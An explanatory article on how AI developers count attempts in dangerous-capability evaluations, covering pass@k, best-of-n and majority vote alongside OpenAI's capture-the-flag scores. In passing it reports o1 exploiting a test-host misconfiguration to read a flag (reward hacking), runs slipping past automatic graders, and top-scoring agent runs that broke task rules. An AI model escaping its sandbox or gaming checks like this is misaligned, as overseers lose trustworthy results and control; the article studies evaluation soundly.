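# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Count Attempts in Dangerous Capability Results, 2024 to 2026

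## System cards, dangerous capability tests and what counts as an attempt

A system card is the safety report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while Google DeepMind puts the same kind of material in model cards and separate Frontier Safety Framework reports. These documents include results from dangerous capability tests, which check whether the model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out long technical projects, including AI research, on its own. Testers give the model a set of tasks, usually let it try each one several times, and publish a number.

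The same runs can produce quite different success rates, depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios solved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security company, tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long hacking scenarios. The model succeeded in 11% of its attempts on average and solved 5 of the 11 scenarios (45%).

The two figures are consistent because a challenge evidently counts as solved if any attempt at it succeeds, while the average includes zeros for the six unsolved challenges. For the average to be 11%, the model must have succeeded in roughly a quarter of its attempts on the other five. So it could solve nearly half of the challenges, but usually not on a given attempt. The 5 of 11 is more relevant to someone who can rerun the model many times, and the 11% to someone who gets only one attempt before triggering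 an alarm.

### What the developers test

Most of a system card covers topics other than hacking or weapons. The GPT-5.4 card covers forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), health advice and bias before it reaches severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" for severe risks: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the earlier card for its o1-preview and o1-mini models, OpenAI (2024) also rated persuasion and called the third category model autonomy.

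Cyber tests come in a few forms. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the model has to recover a hidden text string from a deliberately vulnerable program or server. Other tests use known flaws in real web applications. The most elaborate is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step intrusion from start to finish.

Biology tests are mostly questions and answers. OpenAI, for example, asks its models what went wrong in a laboratory procedure that contains a planted error, and compares their answers with those of PhD scientists with bench experience. Some of the questions test tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down.

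The tasks in autonomy tests are more like those of a job. In 2024 they included fixing real software bugs, setting up a server that runs another AI model, and renting computing power from a cloud provider. By 2026 OpenAI was also asking models to reproduce code changes from its internal repository and to diagnose 20 research problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

Testers don't run multiple-choice questions and simulated network intrusions the same number of times. This is unsurprising, since a question takes a model seconds or minutes and an intrusion can take hundreds of steps.

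### How a score reaches a decision

Each of the three developers has published a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all three belong, describes what these frameworks have in common. A company identifies the severe risks, sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. The companies differ in how directly test scores affect the decision to add safeguards.

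OpenAI has the most direct route from test scores to a capability level. Its two upper levels are High and Critical. High in cybersecurity means, roughly, that the model removes a bottleneck that now keeps attackers from operating at scale. No test measures that outright, so OpenAI uses three benchmarks as canaries. A model has to do very well on all three to count as High, but doing so doesn't prove that it is. GPT-5.4 Thinking met every canary threshold, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". The way testers summarize repeated attempts could therefore matter a lot, because a model that misses a threshold when they average its attempts might meet it when one success in many is enough.

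People still make the final decision. In 2024 an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the scores and set the risk level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* cited both evaluation results and expert assessments as reasons for not ruling out a Critical level in Astra, a model then in development. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. This meant stronger safeguards both during development and before release. By then OpenAI was revising the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

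Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions of the company's policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and committed it to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic replaced much of that in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it argues the case in periodic Risk Reports. The argument on misalignment in its August *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

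A company can declare a threshold met without any current model passing a test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic declared its threshold for AI research met. Anthropic based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

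Google's approach is somewhere between the two. The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that it is warned before a model reaches that level. Reaching the alert threshold starts a closer assessment and a response plan. The plan may add safeguards or, if Google judges the model still far from the critical level, only reset the alert threshold. For machine learning research, Google may also look at how fast its own work is speeding up, because it reasons that outsiders are unlikely to push a model harder at that task than it does.

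None of these frameworks bases a decision on a percentage alone. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to infer actual risk from test performance as an open question. But readers outside a company see few of its deliberations and use the published scores to judge whether its conclusion was reasonable, so it matters to them what each percentage is a percentage of.

### Why the same model succeeds once and fails the next time

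A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so two runs from the same prompt soon diverge. In a short answer this may only change the wording, but in a hacking exercise it can change which file the model opens first, which weakness it targets and what information it gets back, and all the later steps depend on these.

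Not all models recover from a bad start. OpenAI noticed that o1-preview and o1-mini often had reasonable initial ideas on CTFs but sometimes stuck with a strategy that wasn't working. The result of an attempt by such a model depends a lot on which idea it tries first. The test environment also adds some randomness, for instance when a server responds slowly.

The same card has plenty of results strictly between never and always. In one browsing task, which asked for an entry from a public genetic database, an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 20% of ten runs. On some of the harder autonomy tasks, with 100 trials each, the o1 models "occasionally" got past the automatic grader. (OpenAI read through those runs, found that major parts of the work were missing, and did not count the tasks as passed. The rule for what counts as a success matters too.)

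If a model succeeds at a task in a quarter of its attempts, a tester who runs it once will most likely record a failure. The chance of seeing no success is still about one in three with four independent attempts, and about one in a hundred with sixteen. More attempts give a better picture, but they cost more, and testers still have to reduce the results to one figure. The GPT-5.4 card summarizes its cyber results in three ways. On CTFs, OpenAI ran the model 16 times per challenge and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 tries. On the web-application flaws, it ran three attempts and reported the single-attempt success rate. On the cyber range, it counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 trials succeeded.

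### What one attempt is

An attempt (OpenAI also calls it a "rollout" or "trial") is one independent run of a model on one task from a fresh start. Testers still have to decide a few things before they can count attempts.

Each attempt starts fresh, with an empty conversation, a machine restored to its original state, and nothing carried over from earlier runs. If the model could read its notes from the previous attempt, it would be continuing that attempt, and the two results would not be independent.

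Testers also limit how long an attempt can run. In 2024 OpenAI allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt on its CTFs and 12 attempts per challenge, for at most 720 rounds per challenge, with a reset between attempts. Irregular's 2026 tests in the GPT-5.4 card allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and condensed the transcript every 100,000 tokens so that the model did not run out of context. A "round" and a "turn" may not be exactly the same unit, but one long run in 2026 could include more activity than all 12 attempts in 2024 combined.

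Long runs and repeated short runs are not interchangeable, either. During a long run, the model can learn from its mistakes. Starting a new run loses that learning, but it also drops any bad first idea, which helps a model that tends to get stuck. OpenAI warns that longer runs could reveal abilities that its tests missed.

Testers also need a rule for runs that break for reasons unrelated to the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for a model to fix, OpenAI repeated the o1 models' runs after system failures, such as a frozen container (the sealed-off environment in which the task runs), until it had a valid attempt. If such runs counted as failures and one in ten crashed, a model that otherwise fixes half of the issues would score 45% instead of 50%. Testers can also drop the task. Because of systems problems, OpenAI scored the o1 models on only 477 of the 500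 issues, while the GPT-4o figure beside them covered all 500. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in its web-application benchmark because it had trouble moving the test onto its own infrastructure.

It isn't always obvious that a run is broken. During the o1 tests, a bug kept the target of one CTF from starting. While looking for the cause, the model found a misconfiguration that gave it access to the machine hosting the test. It used that access to start a new copy of the target and read the flag from the logs. The retry rule for software tasks voids a run whose environment never started, but the usual CTF rule counts a recovered flag as a solve. OpenAI discussed the episode as reward hacking, meaning that the model reached the goal by a route the designers hadn't intended.

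Retries inside a run are the hardest thing to pin down. The o1 models were not trained to edit files or execute code, so for SWE-bench Verified OpenAI used Agentless, an open-source scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its run). The scaffold gave the model five tries at producing a candidate patch, the code meant to fix the issue. OpenAI recorded an incorrect attempt only if the model failed after all five. It then averaged three such trials and labelled the result pass@1, which means success in a single attempt, although the result could involve up to 15 tries per issue.

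Whether the label is wrong depends on whether the answer is chosen from the five tries before or after the hidden tests are run. OpenAI explains that the model, like a working engineer, has to make its change without seeing the tests that will grade it. If a try fails only when it yields no usable patch, the model commits to one answer before grading, and it is fair to call this one attempt. If a try can also fail because it doesn't pass the hidden tests, the figure measures success within five attempts. The card's wording fits the first reading better but doesn't quite rule out the second.

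METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, took this approach further with o1-preview. In a simple scaffold, the model did worse on METR's autonomy tasks than the public models of the time. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the model select from several options at each step, and o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. A run in the adapted scaffold is still one run from a fresh start, even though the model gets several tries at each step.

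## The measures: single attempt, success within k attempts, best of n and majority vote

For each pass-or-fail task, testers know n, the number of attempts they ran, and c, the number that succeeded. They can only estimate p, the model's true success rate on the task, which is the share that would succeed if they ran unlimited attempts. Each measure combines the results from a set of tasks into one percentage, and each estimates a different property of the p values.

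### A single attempt: pass@1

pass@1 is the expected share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt, which is just the average of p over the tasks. If a test has three tasks and the model succeeds on them 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time, pass@1 is about 36%.

Pass@1 is an estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds, and testers can calculate it from any number of runs. One tester may run every task once and report the share solved, while another may run every task ten times and average the success rates. Both can call the result pass@1, but the ten-run estimate is more precise. Readers often can't tell which method a tester used. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that most code-writing models come with a pass@1 score, but that the number of samples behind it varies a lot. StarCoder's developers used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models they could reach only through a paid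 interface.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the score from a single run can vary. They ran three open-weight models ten times each on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds and two settings for the randomness of token choice, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within one configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the randomness to zero didn't help, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still vary. By their calculation, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

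Dangerous capability tests have far fewer tasks than SWE-bench, so their scores are noisier. The typical standard deviation in the SWE-bench runs was 1.5 points, and this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The web-application test that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking had 34 tasks. If they were of similar difficulty, scores from single runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Averaging three attempts per task would reduce it to a little over 3.

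More attempts at each task remove only part of the uncertainty in a score. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated a test with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The standard error was about 2 points for the score on those 20 tasks, but about 7 points for the score on tasks of that kind in general. Further attempts would shrink the first error towards zero but leave most of the second, because the test has only 20 tasks. A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous presumably cares about hacking in general, so the larger error is the relevant one.

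### Success within k attempts: pass@k

pass@k is the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Take one task with success rate p. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k for the whole test is the average of this over the tasks.

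*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) took the measure from earlier code-generation research by Kulal and colleagues and applied it to Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems in one attempt and 70.2% within 100. Three of those problems had the single-attempt success rates used in the example above (0.9, 0.17 and 0.005). With 12 attempts, the chances of solving them rise to almost 100%, 89% and 6%, and the average rises from 36% to 65%. Most of that increase comes from the middle problem. Retries add little for a task the model nearly always solves, and 12 attempts are too few to add much for one it almost never solves.

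(pass^k, which looks almost the same in print, is the chance that all k attempts succeed; one agent in the SWE-bench runs had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of only 15.5%.)

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to taking the best of k samples when an oracle, someone who already knows the right answer, picks it. In a hacking exercise, recovering the flag proves that the attempt worked, but many other tasks have no such check. When their strongest version of Codex wrote 100 solutions per problem, an oracle could find a correct one for 77.5% of problems. Picking the solution in which the model had the most confidence gave 44.5%, not much better than the 37.7% from a single try. Pass@k is even less informative for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options gives a pass@12 of 97%.

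Comparing scores measured at different values of k can reverse a ranking. A review by Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024), *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, lists the largest Codex model at 72.31 and StarCoder at 33.60 in the same column. According to the text, StarCoder's score is pass@1 and all the others are pass@100. Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1, so StarCoder was ahead on that measure.

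### Estimating pass@k from the attempts at hand

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed rate c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues use a different formula for each task, and average the results:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n on record, all failed.

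Suppose a tester runs 16 attempts and wants pass@12. If one attempt succeeded, a random draw of 12 includes it with probability 12/16, so the score is 0.75. If two succeeded, the probability that both are among the four attempts left out is 4/16 × 3/15 = 0.05, so the score is 0.95.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Observed rate | Chen estimate of pass@12 | Observed rate put into 1 − (1 − p)^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
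| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 31% | 1 | 0.99 |

The estimate of 0.75 needs explaining, because the last column looks more sensible at first. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the natural guess for p is 1/16, and a task with p of exactly 1/16 has a 54% chance of at least one success within 12 attempts.

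The reason is that some tasks with the same p will show no successes. If a test has many tasks with p = 1/16, each run 16 times, the model never succeeds on about 36% of them, and both formulas give those tasks zero. The Chen formula scores the other tasks high enough to bring the average exactly to the true value of 0.54. With the plug-in formula, the average is about 0.43.

The plug-in formula underestimates the score on average because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. Observed rates scatter above and below the true p, and a rate that is too high raises the score less than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues found that some underestimation remains even when n is more than five times k. It shrinks as n grows, so the same model can seem to improve just because someone ran it more times.

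The Chen formula needs at least k attempts per task. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer. Attempts beyond k reduce the variance of the estimate without changing the quantity being estimated. For a task with p = 1/16, the estimate of pass@12 has a standard deviation of 0.50 with 12 attempts and 0.41 with 16. That is still large, and only averaging over many tasks brings it down to a tolerable level.

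### Why rankings change with k

A test average doesn't show how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Suppose model A has a 20% chance of solving each task on every attempt, while model B always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest. At pass@1, B leads by 40% to 20%. A reaches 36% with two attempts, overtakes B with three at 49%, and reaches 93% with 12. B stays at 40% because retrying doesn't help with tasks it never solves.

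Pass@12 therefore can't be computed from a pass@1 average. Putting B's 40% into the formula gives 99.8%, but B's true pass@12 is 40%. Milletarì and Kundu's general rule is to apply the formula to each task and then average the results.

Real models also cross over. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts each at 25 banking tasks in which they had to check records, get approval from a simulated colleague and make payments.

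| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |

A different model leads each column. Grok and Gemini tie on average success. Sol nearly ties with Opus for first place on that measure but comes last on tasks solved at least once. With only 25 tasks, the differences in average success are within the noise, so the ranking in that column could easily change on a rerun. It is harder to attribute to chance that Grok's 73 successes were spread over 22 tasks while Sol's 85 came from 14.

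Training can also make a model much better on a first try (pass@1) but hardly any better for someone willing to try 20 times (pass@20). In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained small models on maths problems by rewarding correct answers. Training problems that the untrained model had solved in a quarter to half of 256 attempts gained about 37 points, while those it had never solved gained half a point. They explain that when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce, so the model learns only from problems it already sometimes solves. Milletarì and Kundu saw a similar pattern in a larger model on business tasks. Reinforcement training raised its average success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, but the gain was within the noise at five attempts and had almost disappeared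 at 20.

### Working back from pass@k to pass@1

If a card gives only pass@k, with a published figure of P, then the chance that all k attempts at a task fail, averaged over the tasks, is 1 − P. For a task where each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is x = (1 − p)^k, so the chance that a single attempt fails is the k-th root of x.

Taking a root of a number between 0 and 1 never makes it smaller. The average single-attempt failure rate is therefore at least 1 − P, and pass@1 is at most P. For the other side, the root function is a curve that flattens as x rises, so the average of the roots is no more than the root of the average. Single attempts therefore fail at an average rate of at most (1 − P)^(1/k). Together:

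1 − (1 − P)^(1/k) ≤ pass@1 ≤ P

pass@1 is at the lower limit when all tasks are equally hard, as they are for Model A, and at the upper limit when the model either always or never solves each task, as Model B does.

A pass@12 of 80% is consistent with a pass@1 anywhere from 13% to 80%, and a pass@12 of 50% with a pass@1 from 6% to 50%. These ranges are so wide that comparing one model's pass@12 with another's pass@1 will usually not show which model is better.

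A small change in k matters much less. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) uses the same argument to bound pass@k from pass@n for any k larger than n. By its inequality, a model with a pass@12 of 80% has a pass@16 between 80% and 88%.

All this applies to the true pass@k, but a published score is only an estimate, and the difference matters most near the top of the scale. In the table above, five successes in 16 attempts are enough for a perfect pass@12 score on a task. A model could therefore score 100% on a test while failing more than two-thirds of its attempts at every task. Once several models score this high, the measure no longer separates them, even if their single-attempt success rates are far apart.

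The limits also assume that the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed within 12 tries than the pass@12 estimate.

### Solved at least once

Some results are plain counts, like the 5 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios that GPT-5.4 Thinking solved. Such a count is the Chen estimate with k equal to n, because the only possible draw is then the full set of attempts, which scores 1 if it contains a success and 0 if not. If a card gives the number of attempts, the count estimates pass@n. Without that number, the count is hard to interpret, because more attempts can raise it but never lower it.

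It is also a noisy estimate, especially for scenarios a model can only just solve. A model with a 5% success rate on a scenario has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 trials. If the testers ran another 16 trials, the result for that scenario would change about half the time. The model would solve between four and seven of ten such scenarios in about four out of five tests. If one model solved four and its successor solved seven, the two could still be equally capable.

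Tasks with this kind of inconsistent result are common. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the same agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. It therefore solved 97% of the cases at least once but only 47% in all five runs. The overall score barely reflected this inconsistency, with a standard deviation of under one point on a 100-point scale across the five runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result, in which agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of those every time.

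One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but zero successes in n attempts only put an upper limit on its success rate, and that limit falls as n grows. After no successes in 256 attempts, Kim and colleagues could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 1.2%. By the same calculation, after no successes in 16 attempts the rate could still be as high as 17%.

### More attempts than anyone ran

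An attacker may be able to try a thousand times. A tester who has run only 16 long attempts may want to know how likely the model would be to succeed in that case, but no measure shows this directly. If the model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts on average, nearly every batch of 16 will contain no successes, just as if the model could never do the task. Over a thousand attempts, however, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

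*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows why these rare tasks dominate. On any one task, the chance that all attempts fail drops exponentially as k grows. The average failure rate over a whole test often falls much more slowly, because a small share of tasks have tiny success rates. Predicting pass@1000 requires knowing how many such tasks there are, which a short test can't measure.

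Testers can also assume a shape for the spread of success rates and fit it to the counts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and checked its predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem. The predictions were far closer to the measured results than those from the usual method of extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) used mixtures of such curves to predict results for 60 attempts from 5. The average error was between 1 and 7 points, depending on the collection of tests, against 13 to 15 for the plug-in method. The paper still recommends the direct estimate where the tester has made at least k attempts. Its error margins were 25 to 30 points wide with 30 tasks and five attempts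 each.

Singh and Singh are more sceptical. They proved that counts from n attempts per task generally can't determine pass@k beyond k = n, however many tasks there are, because different spreads of difficulty produce identical counts. Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, they calculated how precisely 16 attempts per problem would have determined the results of four tests at k = 1,000. The share of problems still unsolved was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. They don't reject fitted curves, but they argue that forecasts should be published alongside the full range consistent with the data. That seems right for dangerous capabilities, where people worry about the rarely solved tasks and a poor guess about the curve near zero does the most harm.

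### Best of n

Some tasks have a graded score instead of a pass or fail, such as how much faster the model made a program run. Best-of-n is the highest score among n attempts. It goes up with n, as pass@k does with k, and it is higher for models whose scores vary more. Suppose one model averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 48 with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will average about 58 for the first model and 71 for the second.

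*Automating ML for Science* (2026) argues for looking at the best run when the aim is to find out whether an agent can discover something new. On one of its problems, the agent found the key idea in two of four runs, and the two failures hardly matter to a scientist who needs the idea only once.

Best-of-n works badly for ranking models. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Identical runs of a typical pairing varied more than the six pairings' averages did. Keeping the best of three attempts gave a reliably better program, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, close to the 0.85 that a normal distribution predicts. But comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

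The top score also needs checking, since cheating tends to show up in the highest-scoring runs. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Seven such runs among hundreds would barely change an average, but a best-of-n figure may come entirely from one of them, so someone has to read the top-scoring run before publishing its score.

The noise in graded scores averages out over many tasks. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents speed up programs, the same agent's score on the same task moved by 7 to 13 points between runs, but its score on the whole benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds. *Business Arena* (2026) has models run a business in one simulated marketplace, so it doesn't have many tasks to average over. Differences between runs of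 the same model made up 35% of the variation in scores, even with frontier models, and it took about ten runs per model to get a dependable average. A best-of-n score on a handful of tasks is closer to the *Business Arena* case.

### Majority vote: consensus@k

To measure consensus@k, the tester asks the model each question k times and takes its most common answer. The score is the share of questions for which that answer is correct. Consensus@k is related to self-consistency, a technique that Bjarnason and colleagues cite as a way to benefit from run-to-run variation.

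Someone who can't check an answer can still ask the question 25 times and take the most common answer, so majority vote suits knowledge questions. It only works when answers can match exactly, as with multiple-choice options or short facts. It makes little sense for a hacking exercise, where one working attempt in 25 is enough.

Majority voting makes the result on each question more consistently right or wrong. On a question with two options, if the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. If the model picks the right one 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 15% of the time. So consensus@k can be lower than pass@1, while pass@k is always at least as high.

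With more than two possible answers, consensus@k also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Model A is right 20% of the time on every question. If the other 80% of its answers are all the same mistake, its consensus@k is close to zero. If they are spread over ten mistakes at 8% each, its consensus@k approaches 100% with enough votes. Model B stays at 40% either way. Consensus@k therefore can't be calculated from pass@1 without knowing how often the model gives each wrong answer, and a card that reports only the share of correct answers doesn't include that.

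## OpenAI's cyber results: success within twelve attempts

OpenAI has published capture-the-flag results since its GPT-4o card of August 2024, and pass@12 has been its usual measure since the o1-preview card a month later. The test draws on over a hundred challenges from public hacking competitions. An in-house expert judges what skills each challenge needs and files it as high-school, collegiate or professional, and each level gets its own score. These are the scores up to April 2025:

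| Model | Card | k | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final | September 2024 | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final | September 2024 | 12 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, restated | December 2024 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
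| o3-mini | January 2025 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 12 | 53% | 16% | 2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

o3 was plainly a much better hacker than GPT-4o. The two extra attempts explain almost none of the difference: by Singh and Singh's inequality, a model that solves 19% of challenges within ten attempts can't solve more than about 22% within 12. The steps in between are harder to read.

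Oddly, the o1 models did better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones. OpenAI explains that the professional set is much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions the models found were shortcuts the contest organizers hadn't foreseen. In one case the organizers had designed a challenge around an advanced programming trick, but a simple one worked. A challenge's level therefore reflects the solution its organizers intended, which isn't always the one the model found.

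In both 2024 cards for the o1 models, OpenAI noted that it did not use the high-school challenges in any of its risk evaluations. It had exempted them from its rule that every challenge must require real exploitation, such as a chain of two or more steps. o1-preview's improvement from 26.7% to 43.0% on these challenges therefore did not affect its cyber rating, which was Low.

By February 2025, OpenAI had changed either that rule or its description of it. The GPT-4.5 card applies the requirement to "most of" the high-school challenges as well. If OpenAI had replaced the easy ones, GPT-4.5's 53% came from a harder test than o1's 46%. If it had only rewritten the description, the two scores are comparable. GPT-4.5's 2% on professional challenges is easier to interpret. OpenAI didn't train GPT-4.5 to reason at length before answering, as it did the o-series, so one would expect a fall from o3-mini's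 21% on long exploitation problems.

### One model, three sets of scores

o1-preview shows how little a fixed k guarantees, since OpenAI published three sets of pass@12 scores for it within three months.

The two sets of results from September 2024 differ because they came from different versions of the model. OpenAI ran most of its tests on a near-final version, then found a "nontrivial uplift" in the final one. The final version scored about as well as a version of o1-preview without the additional safety training. A score therefore applies only to the version tested, and a version only weeks older can score 16 points lower on the same challenges.

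In the December o1 card, OpenAI put o1-preview at 50%, 25% and 16%. It wrote that these results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones because of "updated evaluation methodology", but didn't explain what had changed. Both cards describe 12 attempts, up to 60 rounds of tool use in each, and over a hundred challenges chosen by the same criteria.

Going from 0% to 25% on the collegiate challenges isn't slight, and luck is a poor explanation. If o1-preview's true pass@12 on that level had been 25% all along, and the level had 20 challenges, the chance of the model failing every attempt at every challenge would have been at most 0.3%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of collegiate challenges, but with ten, the chance would be at most about 6%. So the update most likely changed the challenges, the harness, or the way OpenAI computed the score. Any of these would make the two cards' results incomparable,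 even though both are for 12 attempts.

The restatement also reverses the comparison between o1 and o1-preview. o1 scored higher than o1-preview's September results at all three levels (46% against 43.0%, 13% against 0% and 13% against 7.3%), so a reader comparing only the scores first published in the two system cards would have concluded that hacking ability had gone up. But o1 scored lower than o1-preview's restated December results at all three levels. OpenAI treated the December comparison as the right one, which seems sensible because both models presumably went through the same updated procedure. It attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

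Later cards have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a general caution that the scores shown for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. Comparisons within one card are therefore more reliable than trends drawn across cards.

### What "the best set of rollouts" could mean

By February 2025 OpenAI was describing the procedure in more detail, but the added detail made it less clear. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI writes that it runs 16 rollouts (attempts) per challenge, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". There are at least three ways to read this, because it is unclear how OpenAI gets a score for 12 attempts from 16 and what "best" refers to.

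The most charitable reading is that OpenAI used the standard estimator from Chen and colleagues and that "best set" is just loose wording. That estimator averages over every possible draw of 12 attempts, so it doesn't select a best set.

A more literal reading is that OpenAI picked the most favourable 12 of the 16 attempts at each challenge. Any challenge with a single success would then score 1 instead of 0.75, because the best 12 would always include that success, and the result would really be pass@16. The difference would be small, since the two procedures give practically the same score if the model succeeds at least three times in 16. If a test's published score P is really pass@16, the true pass@12 is at least 1 − (1 − P)^(12/16), which is never more than about 10.5 points below P. For GPT-4.5, the true figures would be no lower than 43%, 12% and 1.5%, instead of the published 53%,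 16% and 2%.

Finally, a "set" could be a batch of 16 attempts with one particular setup. The o1 card lists custom training, scaffolding and prompting among the ways OpenAI tries to get the most out of a model. OpenAI may have run 16 attempts with each setup and reported the best result. This is defensible for a danger test, since an attacker would also use whichever setup worked. But picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to inflate the result. On a test of 40 challenges, 15 of which the model solves about one time in 16, the pass@12 score would vary by about 4 points from one batch to the next, so the best of three equally good setups would score about 3 points too high on average. The size of the effect depends on how many setups OpenAI tried, which the card doesn't give and which probably varies by model.

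The September 2024 scores suggest that OpenAI used the estimator rather than picking the best 12 of 16. The o1 models scored 26.7%, 28.7% and 43.0% on the high-school challenges. If every challenge counted as either solved or unsolved, each score would be a whole number of challenges divided by the same total. No total below 190 can produce all three scores after rounding, and the high-school challenges were only one part of a test that OpenAI described as having over a hundred challenges. So OpenAI was almost certainly giving partial credit on individual challenges, which only the estimator does.

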